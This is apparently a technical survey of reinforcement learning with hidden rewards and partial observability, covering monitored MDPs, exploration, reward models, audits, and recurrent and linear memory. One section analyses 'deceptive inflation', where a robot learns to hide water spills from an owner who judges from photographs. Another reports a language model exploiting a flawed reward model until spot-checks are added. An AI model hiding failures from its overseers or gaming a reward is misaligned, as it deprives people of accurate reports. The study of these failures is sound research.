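The agent observes the full state of both the environment and the monitor, so some memoryless policy is optimal. Finding that policy is difficult because the learning algorithm must handle steps where the reward is missing.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) compared three ways of handling those steps. Their simulated robot works in a 10-by-10 room with eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for pouring water on the floor. At any step, the robot can give up 0.2 of reward to make that step's reward visible. All three learners used a neural-network version of Q-learning.

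The first learner counted hidden rewards as 0. Watering a dry plant then seemed to earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after the monitoring penalty, but nothing without monitoring, so the robot never stopped using monitoring. The second learner skipped every step with a hidden reward and so learned nothing about acting unmonitored. As a result, the robot accepted the monitoring penalty whenever it watered a plant.

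The third learner trained a network to predict rᴱ from the steps where it was visible, and used the prediction on all steps. This works because the monitor doesn't affect rᴱ, so a reward seen with monitoring also applies without it. The robot soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. In environments with finitely many states, Q-learning with such a reward model converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep reaching every combination of states and actions, each reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

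### Why optimism fails

Learning a reward model requires data that the usual ways of exploring may never collect. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate this with a corridor that has a low-value coin at the left end and a high-value coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the left coin. It receives the value of any coin it takes, but it sees that value only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button reduces its reward. The best policy is to walk to the right coin without pressing the button.

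*Optimistic* exploration starts with high estimates for everything untried and corrects them with experience. Suppose the left coin is worth 0.1 and the right coin 1, the agent is one step from the left coin and five from the right, γ is 0.9, and taking a coin ends the episode. The agent initially estimates both coins at 1, so going left seems worth 1 and going right 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If rewards are visible, the agent takes the left coin, corrects its estimate to 0.1 and goes right from then on. If rewards are hidden, it takes the left coin but doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays at 1 and it goes left again in every later episode.

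An optimistic agent sees no reason to press the button, because its plans already seem good and the press would only lower their return. *Posterior sampling*, where the agent picks one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were true, has the same weakness, because an agent that knew the coins' values would leave the button alone whatever those values were. The press lowers the return of one episode and is worthwhile only because it raises the return of later ones.

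More frequent rewards wouldn't solve the problem. Parisi and colleagues consider a version where every empty cell has a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. An optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Let N be the lowest of these counts at time t. If log t / N is above a threshold, the agent heads for the state-action pair it has tried least. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, it aims to have tried every pair about 7 times by step 1,000 and about 14 times by step 1,000,000. The number of tries grows without limit, but the share of time spent exploring shrinks towards zero. The agent learns how to reach the chosen pair from an artificial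 reward that it can always observe.

They tested this method against five others on small grid worlds with coins worth 1 and 0.1. They used five kinds of monitor, including one that hid half of all non-zero rewards at random, one that the agent could use at any step by taking a penalty, and one that it had to unlock with a sequence of penalized actions. Each method ran 100 times on each combination of grid world and monitor, and only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs on every combination. Even the random monitor made optimistic agents settle on poor policies. All six methods used a reward model, so the differences came from how the agents explored.

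### Rewards that never become visible

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are *indistinguishable* if the agent would see the same things under both, however it behaved. A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if a single policy is optimal for every reward function that is indistinguishable from the true one. The opposite extreme is a *hopeless* Mon-MDP, where every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits what the agent has seen, so the agent can't use experience to choose between policies. One example is a Mon-MDP where the environment reward is never visible.

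Between these extremes, an agent can aim for the best guaranteed result. Let C be the set of reward functions indistinguishable from the true one, and let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward function R. A *minimax-optimal* policy is

π* = argmax_π min_{R ∈ C} J_R(π).

In practice, the agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent with three exits. The right exit leads to a snake and the upper exit to gold bars. The left exit leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. Suppose the snake is worth −10, the gold 0.1 and the chest 1. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the left exit leads to the chest. An agent that maximised its expected reward would go left only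 if it put the probability of the chest above about 92%.

During training, a pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about every reward it hasn't seen, will avoid places where the reward is only rarely visible. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore use two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes the agent is pessimistic about rewards it has never seen, while in "observe" episodes it earns an artificial bonus for trying to make those rewards visible.

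After n failed attempts to see a reward, the main part of this bonus is 1 − e^(−β/n), an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. With β = 3, this estimate falls from 0.26 after 10 failures to 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying to see the reward. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is noticeably worse than a minimax-optimal one on only a limited number of steps. This limit is inversely proportional to the lowest non-zero probability of seeing a reward.

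One test used a grid with a snake, gold, a chest, a monitor button and several cells with a penalty of 10 that was never visible. Over 30 runs, the algorithm learned to avoid the hidden penalties and reach the chest, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time while switched on. An agent using the 2024 method kept walking through the penalty cells, because its reward model started with random guesses that were never corrected. Starting with pessimistic guesses would fix this in the long run. On 48 benchmark combinations of environment and monitor, the newer algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

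### Generalising from visible rewards

These algorithms treat each state separately, so they learn nothing about one state from a reward seen in another, but a neural network can generalise. In a second experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. Formally, this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot sees rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. The reward model still predicted that watering a dry plant was good everywhere, and the robot earned about as much on the right as on the left. The reward model's average squared error on the right was 1.004 times its error on the left.

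The same tendency caused a failure when they added four cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants beside them. The error ratio rose above two billion, mostly because the model fit the visible rewards almost perfectly. Rewards in this environment lie between −1 and 1, which limits how large the errors can be. The close fit to the visible rewards didn't reveal the model's error on the cacti. The model's success in the first case and failure in the second depended on whether the two halves followed the same rule, which its data didn't show.

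An agent can still be careful with things it hasn't seen. In a third experiment, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They then optimised policies for the average reward under the worst five models in random samples of ten, or for the reward under the single worst. With an ordinary reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policies cut this by about 80% and watered familiar plants somewhat more often. However, the cautious robot had not learned whether the unfamiliar plant needed water, and would have let it dry out if it did.

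### Paying for evidence

When feedback takes resources to obtain, a learner also has to choose which kind to request. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes *audits*, which reveal a hidden event during an episode, from *verification*, which reveals the outcome afterwards. The learner also gets a *proxy*, a signal that takes no resources to obtain but may be wrong, such as a program's own assessment of its work.

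A learner that never verifies outcomes may be unable to learn a good policy, however much other data it has. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same proxy signals and audit results, but every success in one would be a failure in the other. Without checking an outcome, the learner can't tell which world it is in. Any policy's success rates in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so the policy succeeds at most half the time in at least one of them.

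Audits can teach a policy what to remember with far fewer examples than outcomes can. Wang studies tasks in which the outcome depends on the product of k hidden events, each equal to 1 or −1 and hinted at by an earlier cue. As in the Parity Check problem, no single cue reveals anything about the outcome. If each cue has a correlation of μ with its event, the product of all the cues has a correlation of only μᵏ with the outcome, or 0.216 when μ = 0.6 and k = 3. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square, so learning from outcomes takes about eight times as many examples here as learning from audits.

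In Wang's experiments with four hidden events, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much. On four corridor tasks, recurrent policies that also learned to predict audit results came within 0.07 of the best possible return. Recurrent policies trained only on outcomes fell 0.25 to 0.32 short of it and did no better than a policy without memory, even in a version with five to six times the spending. In a grid world that also required navigation, the advantage of audits was not statistically significant.

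Occasional verification can also stop a policy from exploiting errors in a proxy. Let Ŷ be the outcome predicted from the proxy and Y the true outcome, and suppose the learner verifies each episode with probability q. The standard *doubly robust* estimate is Ŷ for unverified episodes and Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)/q for verified ones. If a policy produces failures that the proxy rates as successes, then Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0. With q = 0.05, the estimate is 1 for the 95% of episodes that are unverified and −19 for the 5% that are verified, which averages to 0, the true outcome.

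Wang applied such an estimate to a language model learning arithmetic with a flawed reward model. Training on the reward model alone cut accuracy from 82% to 32%. Verifying 5% of the answers raised accuracy to 98%, the same as verifying all of them.

### Inferring a task from rewarded examples

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent trains without any reward and receives its task afterwards as a set of examples, typically up to 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. It must then perform the task without further training.

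An agent can learn where its actions lead before it knows which states are rewarding. Suppose an action leads to a discounted total of 5 visits to state X and 3 visits to state Y. If the reward is 1 in X and −1 in Y, the action is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If a new task swaps the rewards, the agent can use the same visit totals to calculate that the action is now worth −2, without further learning.

In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) study a method that does this with neural networks. A *backward model* B turns each state s into a list of numbers, B(s). The average of reward times B(s) over the labelled examples is z, a summary of the task. A *forward model* F(s, a, z) represents where action a leads from state s if the agent then follows its policy for task z. The value of the action is the sum of the products of matching numbers in F(s,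 a, z) and z.

Partial observability can affect either half of this calculation. If X and Y look the same, B gives them the same numbers, so equal numbers of 1s and −1s cancel out and z doesn't encode a preference for X. Jeen and colleagues call this *task misidentification*. If F and the policy receive incomplete observations, the agent may have the right task but misjudge where it is, which they call *state misidentification*. They fed noisy observations to each part separately, then to all of them together, and found both kinds of failure.

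Their remedy was to give F, B and the policy separate recurrent networks that each read the last 32 observations and actions. They tested it on three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. In one condition, they added random noise to the observations, and in the other, they blanked each observation with probability 0.2. In five of the six combinations of robot and condition, the method without memory scored less than half as much as an agent that observed the full state.

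Supplying the last four observations and actions helped somewhat with the walker and the four-legged robot but hurt performance with the cheetah. The recurrent version did better in every case except the walker, where the two were similar. With the four-legged robot, its score was close to the one with full observation. Jeen and colleagues also report gains over memoryless versions when the robot's dynamics changed without notice.

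Blank and noisy readings are favourable cases for memory, because nearby readings contain much of the missing information.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

When people provide the reward, their own view may be incomplete. Suppose the plant robot's owner rates each day's work from an evening photograph of the room. The robot sometimes spills water, and it can hide a spill under a rug, where the water rots the floor. When the photograph shows a dry floor, the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot spilled nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a spill. If the return is 1 for a day without a spill and −1 for a day with a hidden one, the owner's score is the expected return given those beliefs, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

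| What happened | True return | Photograph | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spill | 1 | Dry floor | 0.8 |
| Spill left in view | 0 | Wet floor | 0 |
| Spill hidden under the rug | −1 | Dry floor | 0.8 |

If the robot spills water on half the days and leaves it in view, its average true return is 0.5 and its average score is 0.4. If it hides every spill, its true return falls to 0 and its score rises to 0.8. A learning algorithm that maximises the owner's scores therefore trains the robot to hide spills, even though the owner is honest and already somewhat suspicious.

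The owner might eventually realise that half of all dry floors conceal a spill. The score for a dry floor would then fall to 0, the same as for a wet one, so the robot would neither gain nor lose by hiding spills.

Scoring from partial observations can also reward a robot for needlessly proving that it did well. Suppose the robot can place a moisture meter in the photograph to prove that there was no spill. The wasted effort lowers the true return from 1 to 0.9, but the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the owner is now certain. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed both effects in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) and named them *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*.

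They also asked when a learner could recover the true return by modelling what the judge believes. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the unknown returns for no spill, a visible spill and a hidden spill. Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so we can set g₂ = 0. With enough comparisons between dry and wet photographs, the learner can work out that

0.9g₁ + 0.1g₃ = 0.8.

The true values, g₁ = 1 and g₃ = −1, satisfy this equation. So does g₁ = g₃ = 0.8, which would make hiding a spill as good as never having one. A reward model trained on the photographs alone scores both cases at 0.8.

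Feedback given under different beliefs can determine the reward function, even though more feedback of the same kind can't. Suppose the owner rates the photographs again after learning that half of the dry floors hide a spill. The new scores give 0.5g₁ + 0.5g₃ = 0. Together, the two equations have only one solution, the true one, so the learner finds out how bad a hidden spill is even though the owner never saw one.

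Let b(τ | o) be the probability that the judge gives to trajectory τ after seeing o. The judge's score for o is then Σ_τ b(τ | o) g(τ). In general, given b, a learner can recover the returns up to a constant if any two candidate return functions whose scores differ only by a constant also differ only by a constant themselves. Restricting the candidates makes this condition easier to meet. For example, if the return must be a sum of rewards for single steps, a step that the judge sees clearly in one trajectory has the same reward when it is hidden in another.

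The requirement to know b is hard to meet, because people may not hold consistent probabilities and a designer can only estimate them. Small errors matter most when the judge's beliefs vary little. If the owner's two beliefs were 0.9 and 0.8, an error of 0.1 in one score would change the estimated gap between g₁ and g₃ by 1. To apply the recovered returns to a particular day, the learner also needs its own record of what the robot did, such as a log of its movements.

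### What memory can repair

Memory helps if the missing fact left a trace in earlier observations. A judge who had watched a video of the whole day would remember the spill that the rug now covers. If no camera ever showed that part of the floor, remembering all the footage would not help, and the owner would need a moisture sensor. Likewise, the robot among the cacti could have stored every reward it saw without learning that watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1. Only a person or instrument in the unmonitored half could have supplied that fact.

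The agent in the button corridor can learn what the coins are worth without a new sensor, as long as it explores well enough to use the monitor it already has. Once the reward model contains those values, a memoryless policy can walk straight to the larger coin.

Some tasks require memory as well as more information. In Wang's corridor tasks, the audits provided information about hidden events that training on outcomes had failed to extract, but the policy still had to remember the early cues until it had to decide.

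## What memory adds, and which kinds suffice

A policy can remember an early cue in many ways, from keeping its last few observations to running a neural network over its whole history. A delivery task from Baisero and Amato helps compare them. A cart moves along a road of five cells, earning a reward of 1 for picking up a load at the left end and 1 for dropping it off at the right end. It observes whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or somewhere in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The best policy drives back and forth, earning a reward every 4 steps.

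A memoryless cart gets the same observation in all three middle cells, whichever way it is going. As in the corridor with a return trip, the best it can do there is choose either direction with equal probability. On average, a round trip then takes 2 × 4² = 32 steps, and the cart earns a reward only every 16 steps.

### Windows of recent observations

An agent can treat a window of its last n observations as a single, larger observation, as in Loch and Singh's experiments, and still use any algorithm for memoryless policies. It can then learn anything that depends only on the last n steps. For example, a robot can work out its speed from two successive positions. *POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) calls problems that a short window can solve *weak* POMDPs. In a *strong* POMDP, useful information can come from any point in the episode, so a short window isn't enough.

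The number of possible windows grows quickly with their length. With 30 observations, as in Sutton's grid, there are 900 windows of length two and 27,000 of length three. The window must also cover the longest delay in the task. The cart needs its last four observations, because in the last middle cell the only evidence of its direction is the end it left three steps ago. On a road of 100 cells, it would need its last 99 observations.

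Remembering the last action works better here. The cart can repeat that action except at the two ends, where it turns round, and this works on a road of any length. But if the cart sometimes has to stop in the middle to let traffic cross, its last action after a stop is "wait", which doesn't indicate which way it was going. It needs a memory that it can keep unchanged while it takes other actions.

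### Bits that the agent writes

A designer can give the cart a switch that it can see and set. Each action then chooses both a move and a switch position. The cart uses the switch like the single bit in the corridor, changing it only at the two ends. One switch is enough for a road of any length, with any number of stops.

More generally, let the memory take k values. The policy π(a, m′ | o, m) reads the current observation o and memory value m, and chooses an action a and a new memory value m′. This is a finite-state controller, and it is also a memoryless policy for a larger problem. The states of the larger problem are pairs (s, m), its observations are pairs (o, m), and its actions are pairs (a, m′). Its transition probabilities are

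T((s′, n) | (s, m), (a, m′)) = T(s′ | s, a) if n = m′, and 0 otherwise.

The rewards stay the same. Every controller with k memory values corresponds to a memoryless policy for the larger problem, and vice versa. The mathematics is the same whether the memory is a switch on the dashboard or a number inside the program.

The results about memoryless policies therefore still apply, with (o, m) in place of o. For example, let D again show whether the agent has already reached a goal, and let M be its memory value. The action can depend on D only through O and M, so

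I(D; A) ≤ I(D; O) + I(D; M | O) ≤ I(D; O) + log₂ k.

A memory with k values can add at most log₂ k bits to what the current observation tells the agent about its past.

The search for a good policy gets harder as k grows, because the number of deterministic policies rises from |A|^|O| to (k|A|)^(k|O|). For the cart, with two actions and three observations, one bit of memory raises that number from 8 to 4,096. The learner also has to discover writing and reading together, because setting the switch helps only if the cart uses it to choose a direction, and using it helps only if the cart sometimes sets it. A method that improves one at a time can get stuck with a policy that does neither.

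In the tiger problem, the return depends on the number of memory values. Suppose the episode ends when the agent opens a door. A simple controller remembers how many more sounds have favoured one door as the safe one than the other, and opens a door once its lead reaches n. Before each new sound, the lead is at most n − 1 for either door, so the controller needs 2n − 1 memory values. It opens the safe door with probability P = 0.85ⁿ / (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ). Each sound moves the lead towards the safe door by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, so the agent listens n(2P − 1) / 0.7 times on average.

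| Lead needed to open | Memory values | Chance of the safe door | Average number of sounds | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Five memory values are enough for the best possible result, even though an agent that listened forever could pass through infinitely many beliefs. This is because once the lead reaches three, listening again lowers the total reward by 1 and can raise the expected reward for opening the door by at most 0.6.

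### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network replaces the k memory values with a list of numbers, h, that can change gradually. In a *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, the update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ.

The network computes the new content cₜ and the gate zₜ from the current input and the old hidden state. Each number in the hidden state h has its own gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old number, and a gate near 1 overwrites it with the new content. A GRU could drive the cart by opening one gate at the ends of the road and closing it in between.

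Because every part of the update is smooth, a learning algorithm can adjust how the agent writes to and reads from memory at the same time, by following the gradient back through earlier steps. The agent can learn what to store without a designer choosing the memory values. But the computer must process the steps in order, and over long sequences the gradient tends to shrink toward zero or grow uncontrollably. Practitioners therefore train on stretches of limited length, and call that length the *context length*.

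Before 2022, researchers often reported that simple recurrent agents did worse than methods built for particular kinds of POMDP. Ni and colleagues found that much of the difference came from how people had implemented the recurrent agents. When they tuned one, it did at least as well as the specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments that the designers of those methods had used.

Several choices that mattered had little to do with memory. When the policy and the value estimate shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn either of two simple tasks, probably because the value estimate's gradient overwhelmed the policy's. Separate networks solved this. On a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities, switching to a different learning algorithm raised the return from 311 to 2,124. The best context length varied from task to task. A walking robot's return more than doubled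 when the context was cut from 64 steps to 5, while raising it from 64 to 400 helped in another task. The recurrent agent also trained slowly, taking 17.5 times as long as a specialised method in one comparison over the same number of simulated steps.

### Why a linear memory can be enough

A *linear recurrent network* has a simpler update, hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + φ(xₜ), where A is a matrix and φ is an ordinary network applied to the current input xₜ. Because the update is linear, a computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, processing 1,024 steps in about ten parallel rounds instead of 1,024 consecutive ones.

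This fast linear memory can work well even though the belief update isn't linear. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the belief to explain why.

Suppose a machine alternates between states 1 and 2 at every step, and a sensor names the correct state with probability 0.9. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that the machine is now in state 1. At each step the states swap, which reverses the sign of L. The sensor reading then adds ln 9, or about 2.2, if it names state 1, and subtracts 2.2 if it names state 2:

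L′ = −L ± 2.2

This update is linear. Starting from even odds, the readings 1, 2, 1 take L to 2.2, then −4.4, then 6.6. The belief in state 1 is then 99.9%, compared with 90% for an agent that uses only the last reading. In general, the logarithm turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, but the logarithm of the sum over possible previous states is still non-linear. If every state has exactly one predecessor, that sum has a single term and the update is linear. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear network can then reproduce the log-belief exactly, with one hidden number per state. If the agent's actions affect the transitions, the matrix A has to depend on the action.

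Now suppose the machine fails to alternate with a small probability ε. After 100 regular steps, L may be far from 0, and if the machine then skips a swap, L has the wrong sign. The linear memory needs roughly another 100 readings to correct it. Zhao and colleagues therefore make old evidence fade:

wₜ = (1 − δ) P wₜ₋₁ + δ log O(oₜ | ·)

Here w has one number per state, P shifts those numbers according to the regular transitions, and the last term is the evidence from the new observation. The agent's best guess is the state with the highest number. With a small δ, the memory averages over many readings, which reduces the effect of sensor noise, while a large δ lets it recover quickly from an irregular move.

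The best compromise makes δ proportional to 1/log(1/ε), so the memory reaches back about log(1/ε) steps. The chance of an irregular move in that time is of order ε log(1/ε), and without one the agent almost always has enough evidence to identify the state. The long-run probability of guessing the wrong state is therefore of order ε log(1/ε). Up to a constant that depends on the problem, this is 0.046 for ε = 0.01 and 0.007 for ε = 0.001. The exact belief has an error of the same order, so a linear memory loses little when transitions are nearly deterministic. The proof assumes that no two states produce the same pattern of observations as the environment runs through its regular cycle.

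Zhao and colleagues also tested the design in RingWorld, where an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. Each move has a 0.05 probability of overshooting and a 0.05 probability of slipping. A policy that used their fixed linear memory quickly reached a high return, and only a policy that received the exact belief did better. The logarithms of the exact belief contained the same information but worked badly as an input, because they kept drifting downwards during the episode. A trainable version of the linear memory with 12 hidden numbers matched a standard linear network with 256.

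The theory doesn't cover environments with very random transitions, but memory of any kind may be of little use there. If the machine switches state with probability 1/2 at every step, past readings give no information about its present state, so only the latest reading is useful.

### Frozen, random networks

A recurrent network may be useful as memory without any training. In a linear network, the hidden state is a sum of all past inputs, each multiplied by the recurrent weight matrix A once for every step since it arrived. If A is random, different histories nearly always lead to different hidden states, so another network can learn to extract what it needs from the hidden state.

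Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested this with two designs, a GRU and a *linear recurrent unit*, or LRU. They froze the recurrent part at its random starting values and trained the rest of the agent as usual. This cut the number of trained parameters by 47% to 70%. The table compares average returns, except in the first row:

| Test | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
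|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit (steps) | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| 18 memory tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 7 robot-control tasks with hidden positions or velocities | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 video games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen LRU did about as well as the trained one, and better on the video games. The frozen GRU lost 11% on the memory tasks and 5% to 8% on the others. In both agents, each recurrent layer fed into a small trained network that mixed its outputs. Freezing these networks as well cut the LRU's score on the memory tasks from 0.464 to 0.392 and the GRU's from 0.386 to 0.341.

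Counting may be an exception. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed on three tasks that required them to count or add up evidence. Those agents used a different learning algorithm, so the frozen memory may not be the cause. CountRecall, one of the four video games, also involves counting, and the frozen and trained agents finished with similar scores on it. But a fully trained LRU earlier scored only 0.23 to 0.36 out of 1 on this game in *POPGym Arcade*, so a frozen network could match a trained one without doing well.

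### Transformers

A transformer keeps its past inputs instead of compressing them into a hidden state. At each step it compares the current input with every earlier one in its context and takes a weighted average, giving the most weight to the inputs it has learned to treat as relevant. The agent doesn't have to decide in advance what to store, so it can use a detail whose importance became clear only later. But it has to store the whole context, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context's length. Like an agent with a simple window, it can't use anything older than its context.

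Zhao and colleagues say transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than in other work on sequences, partly because of this growth in computation. Transformers can still beat memoryless agents, as one did in the tests by Tao and colleagues described earlier.

### How much memory a task needs

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least memory a policy needs to reproduce a given expert's behaviour. In the main example, a robot sees a cue that shows which side of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in. The cue disappears, and the robot waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it. All four combinations of side and slot are equally likely.

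The robot needs 2 bits of memory before the grasp, 1 bit between the grasp and the placement, and none afterwards. Its action during the first wait requires no memory, because the expert waits in the same way whatever the cue showed. But if a designer gave the robot only the memory that each action requires, the robot would forget the cue during this wait and be unable to choose a side later.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the episode. Two histories can share a memory value if they meet two conditions:

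- The latest observation and the expert's current behaviour are the same after both.
- Whatever happens next, if it could happen after either history, the two extended histories can again share a memory value.

During the first wait, two histories with different sides fail the second condition, because the wait can end the same way after both and the expert then acts differently. After the grasp, histories that differ only in the side can share a value, so one bit of memory is enough.

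The second condition also depends on what the robot will see later. If the slot lights up again just before the placement, the robot doesn't need to remember it. Histories with different slots can share a memory value because they lead to different observations before the difference matters.

Li and colleagues measure memory by its entropy given the current observation, which is an average. If one of the two slots were correct 90% of the time, remembering which one is correct would take only 0.47 bits on average, though the memory would still need two values. The calculation is harder when there are three histories and the second can share a value with either the first or the third, but the first and third can't share one. If all three are equally likely, the best solution gives the second history the same value as one of the others, which takes 0.92 bits instead of the 1.58 needed to keep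 all three apart.

The amount of memory an agent needs depends on the behaviour, not on the environment's complexity. In another task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, which affected how the robot's arm moved but not which actions the expert chose. The robot did not need to remember anything about the mass before grasping the object, and networks trained to imitate the expert stored at most 0.1 bits at that stage. Networks that Li and colleagues also trained to identify the mass stored up to 8.7 bits.

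A memory that is large enough in principle may still be too small for training to succeed. One task required storing 3 bits, which takes eight memory values. With exactly eight, none of 24 training runs passed the test of whether the memory stored what the task needed. Five runs passed with 12 values, 15 passed with 16 values, and 23 passed with 24 values. Long delays also caused failures. When a network had to hold 2 or 3 bits for 100 steps, none of 32 runs passed.

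The training signal also made a large difference. In five versions of the grasping task, a memory trained to match the internal state of a network that saw the whole history passed in 3 of 40 runs. A memory trained to predict the expert's future actions passed in 36 of 40. Unlike predicting the current action, predicting an action 20 steps ahead immediately trains the network to store the cue.

These results concern imitation of a fixed expert. An agent that learns from reward may need less internal memory, because it can wait differently from the expert. It could hold its arm to the left or right, for example, and later read the side from the arm's position. Li and colleagues checked for this in their robots, since a policy that stores one bit in its posture seems to need less memory than it uses.

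### What the memory has to keep

Baisero and Amato prove that a summary good enough to predict future observations may not be good enough for acting. Designers often assume that it will be when they train a memory to make such predictions. Each entry in Baisero and Amato's summaries, called *predictive state representations*, is a probability, such as how likely the cart is to observe the loading end if it moves left now. A small set of such entries determines the probability of every possible sequence of future observations.

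For the cart, a summary with five entries is enough. The entries depend on the cart's position but not on its load, because a loaded cart and an empty one that start in the same cell and take the same actions will observe the same things. But at the left end the reward is 1 for an empty cart and 0 for a loaded one, so the reward can't be calculated from this summary.

In general, there may be no function, linear or nonlinear, that maps the predictive state to the expected reward. The proof uses a POMDP with many states but only one possible observation. Every prediction about future observations is then certain, so the predictive state never changes. The agent's belief about the hidden state can still change as it acts, and this can change the expected reward.

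Baisero and Amato also give an exact condition for when a linear formula works. Each entry in the summary has a list of its probabilities from every state, and each action has a list of its rewards in every state. A linear formula works if and only if every reward list is a weighted sum of the probability lists. For the cart, every probability list gives the loaded and empty states the same number, so any weighted sum does too. The rewards at the ends differ between loaded and empty, so no linear formula can produce them.

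The best linear approximation gives the cart a reward of 0.5 at either end, loaded or not. Driving back and forth then seems to earn 0.5 every 4 steps, and staying at one end 0.5 every step, so an agent that plans with the approximation drives to one end and stops. Its true return was 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random moves.

Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard test problems and found that 8 did not meet the condition. They could solve 6 of the 8 completely, and in 5 of those the approximate reward led to a worse policy. Adding predictions of future reward to the summary restored the optimal policy in all 6.

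A memory trained only to predict observations can thus leave out information the agent needs, such as the cart's load, which determines the reward. It can also keep information the agent doesn't need, such as the mass of the object in Li and colleagues' work, which changes what the robot observes but not what it should do.

### Testing whether a benchmark needs memory

An agent with memory can beat one without it for reasons other than memory. Tao and colleagues found that on some simulated robots, a recurrent agent that observed only positions did better than a memoryless agent that observed the full state. Memory can't have given the recurrent agent more information than the full state contains, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as a type of network that was easier to train. Ni and colleagues had seen the same pattern, and suspected that the settings they had tuned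 for the recurrent agent didn't suit the agent that saw the full state.

Tao and colleagues therefore propose testing a benchmark before using it to compare kinds of memory. The researcher trains the same kind of agent twice, once on the ordinary observations and once on observations with more information about the state, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Tao and colleagues call the environment *memory-improvable* if the second agent does clearly better. The two scores give a floor and a ceiling for agents with memory.

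The other settings can change the result by as much as memory does. In a maze task, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 generally improved the agents' scores, even with the same total experience. Wider networks also helped, but by less and less as the width grew. The researchers recommend using the same settings for every agent in a given environment.

The choice of extra information matters too. Suppose a fresh coin toss at every step decides which of two levers gives a reward of 1. An agent that saw the coin would get 1 per step and an agent that didn't would average 0.5, but remembering past tosses would not help. A gap between the two agents therefore shows that one lacks useful information, but that information may not be in the history. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem in Battleship by giving the better-informed agent a grid of all its past hits and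 misses instead of only its last result. The ordinary agent could have remembered everything in the grid, so memory could close the whole gap. If the better-informed agent were shown where the ships are, it could achieve a return that no memory could match. The lambda discrepancy takes less computation to indicate that information is missing, but it doesn't measure how much return the agent loses as a result.

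Changing the observations can also change their format, in which case the two agents need different networks. *POPGym Arcade* avoids this problem with seven video games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version with the same rules, actions and image size. Agents that used an LRU for memory scored similarly in both versions of most games. The clear exception was Navigator, where they scored 0.91–0.94 in the fully observable version but only 0.32–0.44 in the partially observable one.

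### When memory hurts

In the fully observable versions of the paired games, a memoryless network already has all the information it can use, so agents don't need memory. Wang and colleagues found that a MinGRU (a simplified GRU) and a simplified transformer both did noticeably worse there than the memoryless network, while the LRU did slightly better. They could not tune each design separately, so better settings might reduce these differences.

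They then measured how strongly the agents' value estimates responded to each past observation. In a fully observable game, only the latest image matters, and the networks had a direct connection that let them bypass the memory. The estimates still responded to images from throughout the episode, even in CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, so the agents had learned to use old observations that contained nothing useful.

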